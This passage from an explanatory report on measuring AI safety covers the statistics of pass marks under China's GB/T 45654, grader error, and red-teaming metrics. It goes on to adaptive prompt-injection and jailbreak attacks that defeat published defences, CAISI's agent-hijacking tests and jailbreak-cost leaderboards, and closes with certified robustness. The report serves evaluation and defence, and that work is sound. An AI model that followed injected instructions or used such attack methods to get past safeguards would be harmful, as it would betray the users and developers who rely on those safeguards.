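| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for answers appear in the body of the standard. The other marks and all the sample sizes are in an appendix labelled "for reference", which the body cites for the test method only in a note. A provider that followed only the binding text would have to reach 90% but could choose how many questions to ask. The earlier TC260-003, which CSET translated under the same title, listed "safety assessment requirements" in its scope, so the methods may have become less binding in the new version.

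Service providers run the test themselves and repeat it after important updates. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the standard as a reference. Each item is rated compliant or non-compliant. The item on model answers is compliant only if the provider meets every pass mark for answers and refusals and also passes several documentary checks.

The standard sets no penalty for failing. According to its introduction, it supports the filing system for generative AI services that can influence public opinion. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which discusses a draft, describes the requirements as a supporting document for China's 2023 Interim Measures, which regulate these services directly. A failed test would therefore probably matter most when a provider files its service with the regulator. CSET is unsure how enforceable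 the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### What 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 can show

Suppose an assessor puts 1,000 questions to a service and judges 900 of the answers acceptable. The score is 90%, but the assessor wants to know the true rate, which is the share of acceptable answers across all the questions of this kind that people could ask. The usual calculation assumes that the questions are representative, as if drawn at random from that population, and independent, so that failing one question doesn't make the service more likely to fail another.

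The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the true rate by chance. Its formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 90% on 1,000 questions, it is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.9 points, on either side of the score, from 88.1% to 91.9%. If assessors repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

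With 200 questions, the margin would be 4.2 points. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. This is why the standard's sample of 4,000 items is enough to check a training set of almost any size, with a margin of about 0.6 points around a score of 96%.

A service can therefore pass even though its true rate is below 90%. If the true rate is 89%, the assessor should expect 890 acceptable answers, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 9.9. A count of 900 or more is only about one standard deviation above that, so the service passes about 17% of the time. The same calculation for other true rates gives:

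| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of scoring at least 900 out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The test can reliably distinguish a service at 88% from one at 92%, but not one at 89% from one at 91%. A regulator that wants to be confident the true rate exceeds 90% could require at least 916 acceptable answers, because a service at exactly 90% would reach that number only about 5% of the time. But a service with a true rate of 91%, which should pass, would then fail about 73% of the time. Asking more questions reduces both kinds of mistake. With 10,000 questions and a pass mark of 9,000, a service at 89% would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

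Retesting makes passing by luck more likely. The standard doesn't limit the number of attempts, and a service at 89% has a 52% chance of passing at least one of four independent tests. But the standard requires 90% in both the human check and the software check. If each check used its own random sample and graded perfectly, a service at 89% would pass both only about 3% of the time. The standard doesn't rule out using the same 1,000 answers for both checks, which would give no such protection.

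Chance can also explain why two laboratories disagree about MailAgent, which passes if at most 5 of 500 attacks succeed. If the true success rate of these attacks is 1%, a laboratory would pass MailAgent about 62% of the time. Two competent laboratories that each sent their own 500 emails would then reach different verdicts nearly half the time. A standard could reduce such disputes by requiring larger samples, or by specifying in advance that laboratories pool their results when they disagree.

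### Rare failures and the 3/n rule

A model can meet a 90% pass mark across 31 risks while failing every question on one of them. A bank of 2,000 questions might contain only 20 about privacy, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. If the model revealed private information in all ten answers, it could still score 99%.

For serious failures, an assessor may want to see none at all, but even a perfect result leaves some doubt. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

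(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If MailAgent stopped all 500 attacks, the assessor could conclude with 95% confidence that attacks of that kind succeed less than 3/500, or 0.6%, of the time. If 5 succeeded, which is still a pass, the upper limit would be about 2.1%. The approximation is too rough for the ten privacy questions because p is no longer small. The exact equation gives an upper limit of 26%, so ten good answers would be weak evidence that a service protects privacy.

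To show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, the assessor sets 3/n equal to 1/10,000, which gives about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the assessor needs about 47,000. Running that many trials is feasible if a script runs them and judges the results, but not if an expert has to read every answer. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a widely used product. An agent that handled a million hostile emails a day would fail about 100 times a day, and an attacker who can keep sending emails can try repeatedly.

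### Fixed question sets and the wider population

These calculations depend on what the assessor wants the score to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in a test set, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

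If a model always gives the same answer to the same question and scores 90% on a bank of 2,000 questions, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, with no sampling error. Its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy across the wider population of questions the bank represents, still has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, because a different set of 2,000 questions would have produced a slightly different score. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer usually cares about generalized accuracy, since customers will ask questions that aren't in the test.

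The margin for generalized accuracy is meaningful only if the questions resemble a random draw from that population. Under GB/T 45654, the provider writes the question bank. The minimum numbers for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider of a 2,000-question bank could fill the other 870 with subjects its model handles well. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model, but doesn't require the provider to keep the final test questions separate. If the model has trained on the test questions, its score is likely to overstate its true rate, and a larger sample won't correct this. Programmes such as the one described in MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* test models on data their developers have not seen.

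Using similar questions makes a score less precise. Suppose a provider writes 100 questions and then writes ten versions of each to reach 1,000. A model that fails one version will probably fail several others, so the 1,000 answers contain less information than 1,000 independent answers would. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, and the 1,000 questions give about as much information as 270 independent ones. The margin around a 90% score grows from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and a service with a true rate of 89% would pass about 31% of the time instead of 17%.

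Repeating a question shows how consistently the model answers it, but doesn't show how the model would handle a new one. If a model gives nearly the same result each time, running the same 100 questions ten times provides little more information than running them once.

### What mixed models add

Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical method for such data, the *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM). In a simple version, each language model has an ability a and each question has a difficulty d. The probability p of a correct answer then follows from

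log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a population of questions and estimates how widely they vary. If the questions come in groups, such as rewordings of the same question, the analyst can add a term for each group to account for the fact that answers within a group tend to agree.

Keller and colleagues applied generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) to 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, the method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from a simple average, but with narrower intervals. The interval from the common formula, standard deviation divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

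The statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On word problems about small tables of data, they tended to be consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On problems about whether an argument was logically valid, they were less consistent from run to run, and their scores varied less between questions. An evaluator with money for more testing should probably add new questions for the table problems and more runs for the logic problems.

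The statistical method can change how strong a finding looks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared comments by human and AI reviewers on scientific papers. When the researchers averaged the results for each paper, the difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 was borderline, with a p-value of 0.046. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none.) A mixed model that used every comment, with a term for each paper, gave a p-value below 0.001. The researchers attribute the lower p-value to the mixed model's greater statistical power.

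The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution. GLMMs provide some ways to check these assumptions, but a developer and an assessor could still choose different models and reach different verdicts on a score near the pass mark. A baseline that relies on a GLMM should therefore specify the model before testing begins.

### How to report a score

NIST has also drafted guidance on running and reporting such tests, numbered AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a July guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still builds on that draft. NIST planned further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation,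 and in November it published a draft on how much AI helps people carry out tasks, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the AI 800-2 draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims, and avoid generalising beyond what the benchmark covers. Under this guidance, an evaluator would write "900 of 1,000 answers were acceptable (95% interval 88.1% to 91.9%), on questions drawn at random from version 6 of the provider's bank" rather than "the service is 90% safe". The longer version shows readers that the true rate may be below the pass mark, and that the result applies to questions like those in the bank.

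Intervals are just as useful for a published benchmark. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on which the best models are about 67% accurate. If the questions were independent and representative, the margin of error would be about 3.8 points. A 65% pass mark on DualChem therefore could not reliably separate models that deserved to pass from those that didn't when their scores were close to it.

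### When the grader is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the grader judges every answer correctly. In practice, graders sometimes reject acceptable answers and miss unacceptable ones. Suppose a service's true rate is 88%, and the software that grades it rejects 1% of acceptable answers and misses 25% of unacceptable ones. These error rates are invented.

Out of 1,000 answers, 880 are acceptable and 120 are not. The grader wrongly rejects about 9 of the 880, which leaves 871, and wrongly accepts 30 of the 120. The service scores 901 and passes, even though the grader was right about 96% of the answers. A good service can also fail, because if the grader misjudged 5% of acceptable answers and 5% of unacceptable ones, a service with a true rate of 92% would score only about 88%.

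More questions would not solve this problem. They would narrow the confidence interval around 90.1%, but the true rate would still be 88%. An assessor who knows the grader's error rates can correct the score with the formula

true rate = (score − m)/(1 − f − m)

where f is the share of acceptable answers that the grader rejects and m is the share of unacceptable answers that it misses. In the example, this gives (0.901 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.01 − 0.25), or 88%.

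The International Network recommends finding the error rates by comparing automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. But if the service is fairly good, such a sample contains few unacceptable answers. If people checked 200 answers from this service, only about 24 would be unacceptable, and the estimate of m would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The corrected score could then be anywhere from 84% to 90%. The assessor should therefore also test the grader on a set with many unacceptable answers, to measure its misses more precisely.

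For checks of training data, GB/T 45654 sets a pass mark of 96% when people do the checking and 98% when software does. It gives no reason for the difference, but software that misses some bad content would report a higher share of acceptable data than people would. For model answers, the pass mark is 90% for both, and the standard sets no limit on grading errors.

Human graders can be wrong too, especially about risks as broad as "harming the national image". The standard calls for providers to write procedures and criteria for identifying each risk, which should make judgements more consistent. But it doesn't require them to measure how often two graders agree. One team could judge 905 of 1,000 answers acceptable and pass a service, while another judges 895 of the same answers acceptable and fails it.

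## Measuring robustness by attacking the system

Attackers look for wording that works, change it when it fails and reuse it once it succeeds. The calculations behind the Chinese pass marks don't account for this, because they treat test questions as a random sample of what people might ask. To measure robustness against attackers, assessors attack the system themselves, a practice known as red teaming. They usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that get the attacker a forbidden result. The ASR depends heavily on choices the assessor makes before the first attack.

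### Setting up the test

The assessor starts by choosing a threat. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and tries to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as helping to build a weapon. In indirect prompt injection, which CAISI calls *agent hijacking*, the user is the victim. MailAgent's requirement covers this second threat. A system can resist one threat and not the other. If MailAgent's send tool refuses unapproved addresses, a hijacker will struggle to steal the user's files, but that restriction doesn't stop a user from getting help with a phishing email.

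The next choice is the attacker's access and budget. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker may have the model's weights and be able to follow its internal calculations, may see its outputs and the probabilities behind them, or may see only the outputs. MailAgent's attacker sees only the outputs. The budget can be a number of attempts, hours of work or a sum of money. If a report doesn't state the budget, readers can't tell whether "no successful attacks" means none in an afternoon of work or none in a month.

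Each test scenario for an agent needs both an ordinary task the user has asked for and a malicious task the attacker wants done. The assessor should also run the ordinary task without an attack, since an agent that leaks files when no one is attacking it has a controllability problem rather than a robustness problem.

Attacks can be static or adaptive. Static attacks come from a list written in advance and are the same for every system. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat, and the attacker usually revises it after each failure. An assessor who uses adaptive attacks should develop them on one set of tasks and count successes on another. Otherwise, the result may hold only for the tasks used to develop the attacks.

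Finally, the assessor needs a rule for what counts as a successful attack. Suppose a hijacked MailAgent writes an email to the attacker, but the send tool blocks it. One assessor could count the attack as a success because the model obeyed the attacker, and another could count it as a failure because the email was never sent. Both rules are reasonable, but the second measures the whole product rather than just the model.

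### Counting successes

Suppose an assessor gives MailAgent 50 tasks and attacks it ten times on each, and 5 of the 500 attacks succeed. The *per-attempt* rate is 5/500, or 1%. The *per-task* rate is the share of tasks on which at least one attack succeeded. It is 2% if all five successes came on the same task, and 10% if they came on five different tasks.

The per-task rate would probably have been higher if each task had faced 50 attacks instead of ten, so it means little without the number of attempts. The ASR *after k attempts*, often written ASR@k, includes that number. It is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attacks succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

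1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is 1%, this gives about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. If MailAgent's per-attempt rate were exactly 1%, it would meet its limit of 5 successes in 500, but an attacker who sent it 100 emails would probably succeed at least once. A buyer who expects persistent attackers should ask for a limit on the success rate after 100 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. If every attack succeeded against 1% of mailboxes and none succeeded against the other 99%, the success rate would be 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. Attackers also learn from their failures, so a person's hundredth email may be much better than the first. The developer may learn too, and block a sender after a few suspicious messages. To measure the rate after 100 attempts, an assessor has to make 100 attempts, with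 the same blocking as in the real product.

### CAISI's hijacking tests

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes agent hijacking tests that CAISI ran in January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel, the chat service Slack and banking. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and encounters data containing instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI's agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had resisted AgentDojo's attacks best.

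The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model, practising on a random sample of the workspace tasks. On the remaining tasks, their best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about where an agent is working. A test report based only on the existing attacks would have badly understated what a determined attacker could do.

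CAISI also broke the results down by malicious task. The average success rate across five tasks was 57%, but the tasks ranged in severity from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The file theft had a low success rate but would do far more damage than the email. Attempts to make the agent run a malicious program were serious and often succeeded. A baseline that limited only the average success rate could therefore pass an agent that often ran malicious programs, as long as it resisted the other attacks.

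When CAISI made each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the average would have risen to almost exactly 100%, because the chance of 25 failures in a row would be about one in a billion. Some attacks must therefore have failed all 25 times.

CAISI later helped to analyse a public hijacking competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. Participants broke every model at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 139 independent attempts. These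 rates also depend on the participants, because careless attempts lower the rate without making the model safer.

According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more capable models were not consistently more resistant to attack, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to hijack.

CAISI has used the same kind of test to compare models from different countries. NIST reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models in the comparison, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on US frontier models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

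In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI used a design between static and adaptive testing. It tried 31 public hijacking attacks on a development set and picked the most successful one for each combination of model, malicious task and route (email, calendar event or document). It then measured only the selected attacks on a separate test set. The initial pool of attacks was the same for every model, but the final test used the ones that had worked best against each. Another laboratory could repeat this procedure much more easily than the work of a creative red team.

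### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

CAISI's figures of 11% and 81% came from one model. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, looked for the same effect in 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They tuned automated attacks to each defence, revising them based on how the system responded, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

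| Type of defence | Defences | ASR under automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter for inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except PIGuard at 71% |
| Hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time; MELON 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

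Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, had reported 2% for AgentDojo's static attacks, but the adaptive attack reached 96% on the same benchmark. When Nasr and colleagues ran the static attacks themselves, success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as 1%. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every scenario.

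Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that many real attackers lack. They assumed ample computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how difficult it was. When they attacked the filters, their software had access to the filter's confidence that a message was malicious, a score that someone emailing MailAgent would not normally see. The rates are therefore evidence that the defences can fail badly, but they don't measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. They also warn against ranking the defences by these rates, because they tested each defence with the procedure from its original paper.

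The results undermine baselines that rely on a fixed test suite. A developer can train a model on the published attacks, or adjust a filter until it blocks them all, without making the system much harder to attack in other ways. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

MailAgent's requirement has this problem because it specifies what the attacker knows, but not who writes the 500 emails or when. An assessor could reuse emails written for last year's version. Nobody would have used any knowledge of version 2.3 to write them, so a result of 4 in 500 wouldn't support the claim.

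One remedy is to standardise the procedure instead of the emails. The requirement could give three experienced testers 40 hours each with MailAgent 2.3 and a set of practice mailboxes, and then count successes over 500 attacks on mailboxes they haven't used. This makes the test less repeatable, because a second team would write different emails and might reach a different verdict. But a successful attack is still easy to verify, because the assessor can keep the email and anyone can send it again. If the attacks fail, the assessor can only report that this team did not break the system in the time allowed, because ruling out every attack of a given size would take a mathematical proof.

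### MLCommons and the drop under attack

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much worse a system behaves under attack than in ordinary use. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. For a text model, the test has three steps:

1. Software sends the model 1,200 hazardous prompts in twelve categories, such as violent crime and privacy. A second language model grades each response as violating or non-violating, and the safety score is the non-violating share.
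2. An attack generator rewrites every prompt using each of a set of known jailbreak tactics, and the same grader judges the new responses.
3. The *resilience gap* is the safety score minus the score under attack.

Under attack, the average score across 39 models with openly available weights fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, and every model scored lower. The benchmark also converts scores into five grades, mostly by comparing a model's rate of unsafe responses with that of a reference model. "Good", for example, means 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate. Under attack, 35 of the 39 models dropped at least one grade, and none did better than "Good".

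The gap is useful to a developer measuring how much jailbreaks reduce safety, but it would make a poor pass mark on its own. A model that answered every harmful request without any jailbreak would have a gap of zero. In the MLCommons results, prompts about sexual content had by far the smallest gap, 6.4 points, but also the lowest score under attack, 52.9%, because the models scored only 59.3% without jailbreaks. A baseline should therefore limit the share of unsafe responses under attack and use the gap to explain the result.

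The score also depends on which tactics MLCommons includes, because MLCommons weights them equally. Suppose one tactic succeeds 90% of the time and nine others succeed 1% of the time. The average is about 10%, but an attacker who finds the most effective tactic will use only that one. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that including weak tactics dampens the measured effect and that results depend critically on the selection.

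Grading errors are a bigger problem. On a test set that covered all the attack tactics, the grader missed 17.1% of violating responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones. If those rates applied to the benchmark's attacked responses, the standard correction for grader error would give a true score of

(0.601 − 0.171)/(1 − 0.297 − 0.171) = 0.81

or 81%, instead of 60.1%. The same error rates can't apply to the ordinary responses. A grader that wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses could never report a score above 70.3%, but this one reported 79.9%. It probably raises fewer false alarms about ordinary responses than about attacked ones, in which case part of the 19.8-point gap comes from the grader and not from the models. Goel and colleagues consider the grader's accuracy too low for a version 1.0, but stable enough to give meaningful grades.

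MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a plan to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026. In June 2026, the current version was still 0.5, which MLCommons listed as a draft release. It tests text models on single exchanges in English, and MLCommons publishes neither the attacks nor the names of the models. This secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but outside assessors cannot repeat the test without MLCommons' help.

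### Time and money as units

When testers break every system, recording only whether they succeeded can't separate a strong defence from a weak one. UK AISI therefore also measures how long its experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which UK AISI says was for requests about biological misuse. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The experts still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

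The time an expert needs to break a safeguard is easier to relate to a real threat than a percentage is. A regulator might decide that a safeguard that takes a specialist a week to break will deter most individuals, even though it won't stop a government. But a time measured for one kind of request may not apply to others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's work, the speaker estimates about ten minutes for requests that developers have put less effort into blocking. Times for the latest models from different providers also ranged from around 30 minutes to around five hours.

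The time an expert needs to break a system is hard to standardise because experts differ in skill and get faster with practice. If the same person attacks two equally strong models, they may break the second one faster. Expert time is also no longer a good measure of difficulty if software can search for attacks overnight. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

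The research non-profit FAR.AI measures robustness in money instead. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared four frontier models in July 2026 on requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They built attacks from 67 components, most of them from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

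| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower bound, because the testers found no universal jailbreaks to price. If the 1,000 combinations were a simple random sample, the 3/n rule implies that up to 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000.

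The cost also applies only to attackers who use static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out every method that revises an attack in response to the target's answers, including the automated technique UK AISI announced in February. The two models with no universal jailbreaks withstood a large set of static attacks, but the test provides no evidence about adaptive ones. The omission matters less for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, since anyone with a few hundred dollars could already break them.

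### Why success rates rarely compare

Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time in the Gray Swan competition, but more than 90% of the time in tests by Nasr and colleagues, even with Google's Model Armor filter added. The competition's rate covers all attempts, including participants' early failures, whereas the higher rate covers only attacks that software had already refined over many rounds. Different scenarios may also account for some of the difference.

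Models can rank differently depending on the length of the conversation used to attack them. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks over several messages for 15 models. With several messages, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 34.7 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. Cisco sells AI security products and so benefits from alarming numbers, but exaggeration is a poor explanation for changes in both directions. If a baseline doesn't specify the number of messages, the developer can choose whichever test makes its model look more secure.

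Researchers also combine the results of different attacks in different ways. MLCommons averages over all its tactics, while CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 reports the result of the most successful of 31 attacks. For the invented tactics above, the first method would give about 10% and the second 90%.

The measured attack success rate also depends on the grader. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, because an attack can fool an automated grader as well as the target model. MLCommons relied on a single automated grader with known errors. The two groups' rates would have differed even if they had run identical attacks.

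Some comparisons are doubtful even within a single study. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights. The test therefore left out any filters in DeepSeek's own online service. The result is more relevant to a company that plans to run the weights itself than to someone who uses DeepSeek's app.

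An automated attacker may also be better at attacking the models it trained on. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a hijacking test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, inserted instructions into 85 recorded agent sessions. Shade had trained against Claude models, so a higher success rate against Claude than against Beam might be due to that training rather than a weaker defence. The report advises caution when comparing models.

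An assessor can compare two attack success rates with some confidence if both tests used the same threat, tasks, budget, number of attempts, success rule and grader, and gave the attacker an equal chance to adapt to each system. Tests rarely meet these conditions unless one team runs both. A contract or law that sets a maximum attack success rate should therefore also specify the test procedure, since "below 5%" could be trivial to achieve under one procedure and unattainable under another.

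### What a weak fixed test can still do

Defenders of fixed tests can reply that many systems fail even the easy ones. R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, so finding this weakness didn't require an adaptive attack. A fixed test takes few resources, any assessor can repeat it, and a developer can run it after every update to check that an old weakness hasn't returned. Timm and colleagues base their proposed minimum standard on this reasoning. They argue that a model that fails can be broken with widely available techniques, and that other developers already use publicly described defences against those techniques.

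Their data give the reply some further support. Across the two weaker models and five subject areas, the success rates of random and expert combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean that both gave the same order). The random search therefore pointed to the same weak areas as the experts. But both sets of attacks were static, so the correlation doesn't show that a fixed test can predict how a system will do against an adaptive attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best models on AgentDojo's existing attacks, yet new attacks succeeded against it 81% of the time.

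Failing a fixed test shows that a system is vulnerable, but passing isn't enough to show that it is robust. A baseline can therefore use a fixed test as an entry condition. A system that fails is rejected, which saves the cost of a red team, and a system that passes goes on to an adaptive test with a stated budget. If a regulator can afford only the fixed test, the certificate should read "resisted these attacks on this date" rather than "robust".

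Even an entry test needs well-chosen attacks. CAISI found that attacks that worked on the more robust models in the Gray Swan competition were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen but not on any closed model. A test suite of only those 95 would give every closed model in the competition a perfect score. Attacks that have broken a strong model are more informative, but organisers are least willing to publish them, so the assessor may have to get them under a confidentiality agreement.

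The suite also needs to be replaced regularly as developers learn to block the attacks in it. The competition's organisers intend to update theirs every quarter. Results from before and after an update aren't directly comparable, so an assessor who wants to know whether MailAgent 2.4 is more robust than 2.3 has to run the new suite on both versions.

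## Measuring robustness by mathematical proof

A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, whereas a red team that fails to break a system has shown only that its own attacks failed. For an image classifier, a network that gives each picture a label such as "car", a proof might show that the label stays the same as long as no colour value changes by more than 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For a colour picture of just 32 by 32 pixels, that covers more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ different images. Such a guarantee is called certified robustness. It always applies only to changes up to a certain size, because a large enough change would turn a picture of a car into a picture of something else.

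The two main ways to get a mathematical guarantee of robustness are formal verification, which analyses the network's calculations, and randomized smoothing, which runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common output.

### Bounding the output of a network

A formal verifier takes a whole region of inputs at once and calculates limits on what the network can output. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest value each neuron could have, one layer at a time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Two neurons calculate

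y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

and the output is z = y₁ + y₂.

The highest possible y₁ is 1 + 1 = 2, and the lowest is −2. The highest y₂ combines the highest x₁ with the lowest x₂, which gives 1 − (−1) = 2, and its lowest value is also −2. Adding the two intervals puts z between −4 and 4. But x₂ cancels out of the sum, so z equals 2x₁ and can only lie between −2 and 2. The computed interval is too wide because the method treats the neurons as independent. They can't both equal 2, since y₁ would need x₂ to be 1 and y₂ would need it to be −1.

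If the requirement is that z never exceeds 5, the interval bounds prove it. If the limit is 3 instead, the requirement is still true, but the bounds can't prove it, so the verifier returns "unknown". Interval bounds are *sound*, meaning they never prove something false, but *incomplete*, meaning they sometimes fail to prove something true.

The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the region. If it treats x₂ from −1 to 0 and x₂ from 0 to 1 separately, the upper bound on z falls to 3 in both halves, which proves the requirement. Repeated splitting, known as branch and bound, can in principle settle every case, but the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The verifier can also track how each neuron depends on the original inputs. The CROWN method does this with linear formulas and finds the exact range of −2 to 2 in this example.

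### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network's internals. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, asks the classifier to label each one, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. They prove that no change smaller than R can alter the winning label, where

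R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

- R is the certified radius, measured as straight-line distance. To calculate it, square the change in each colour value, add up the squares and take the square root.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value.
- p is a lower bound on the probability that the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. It must be above 0.5.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

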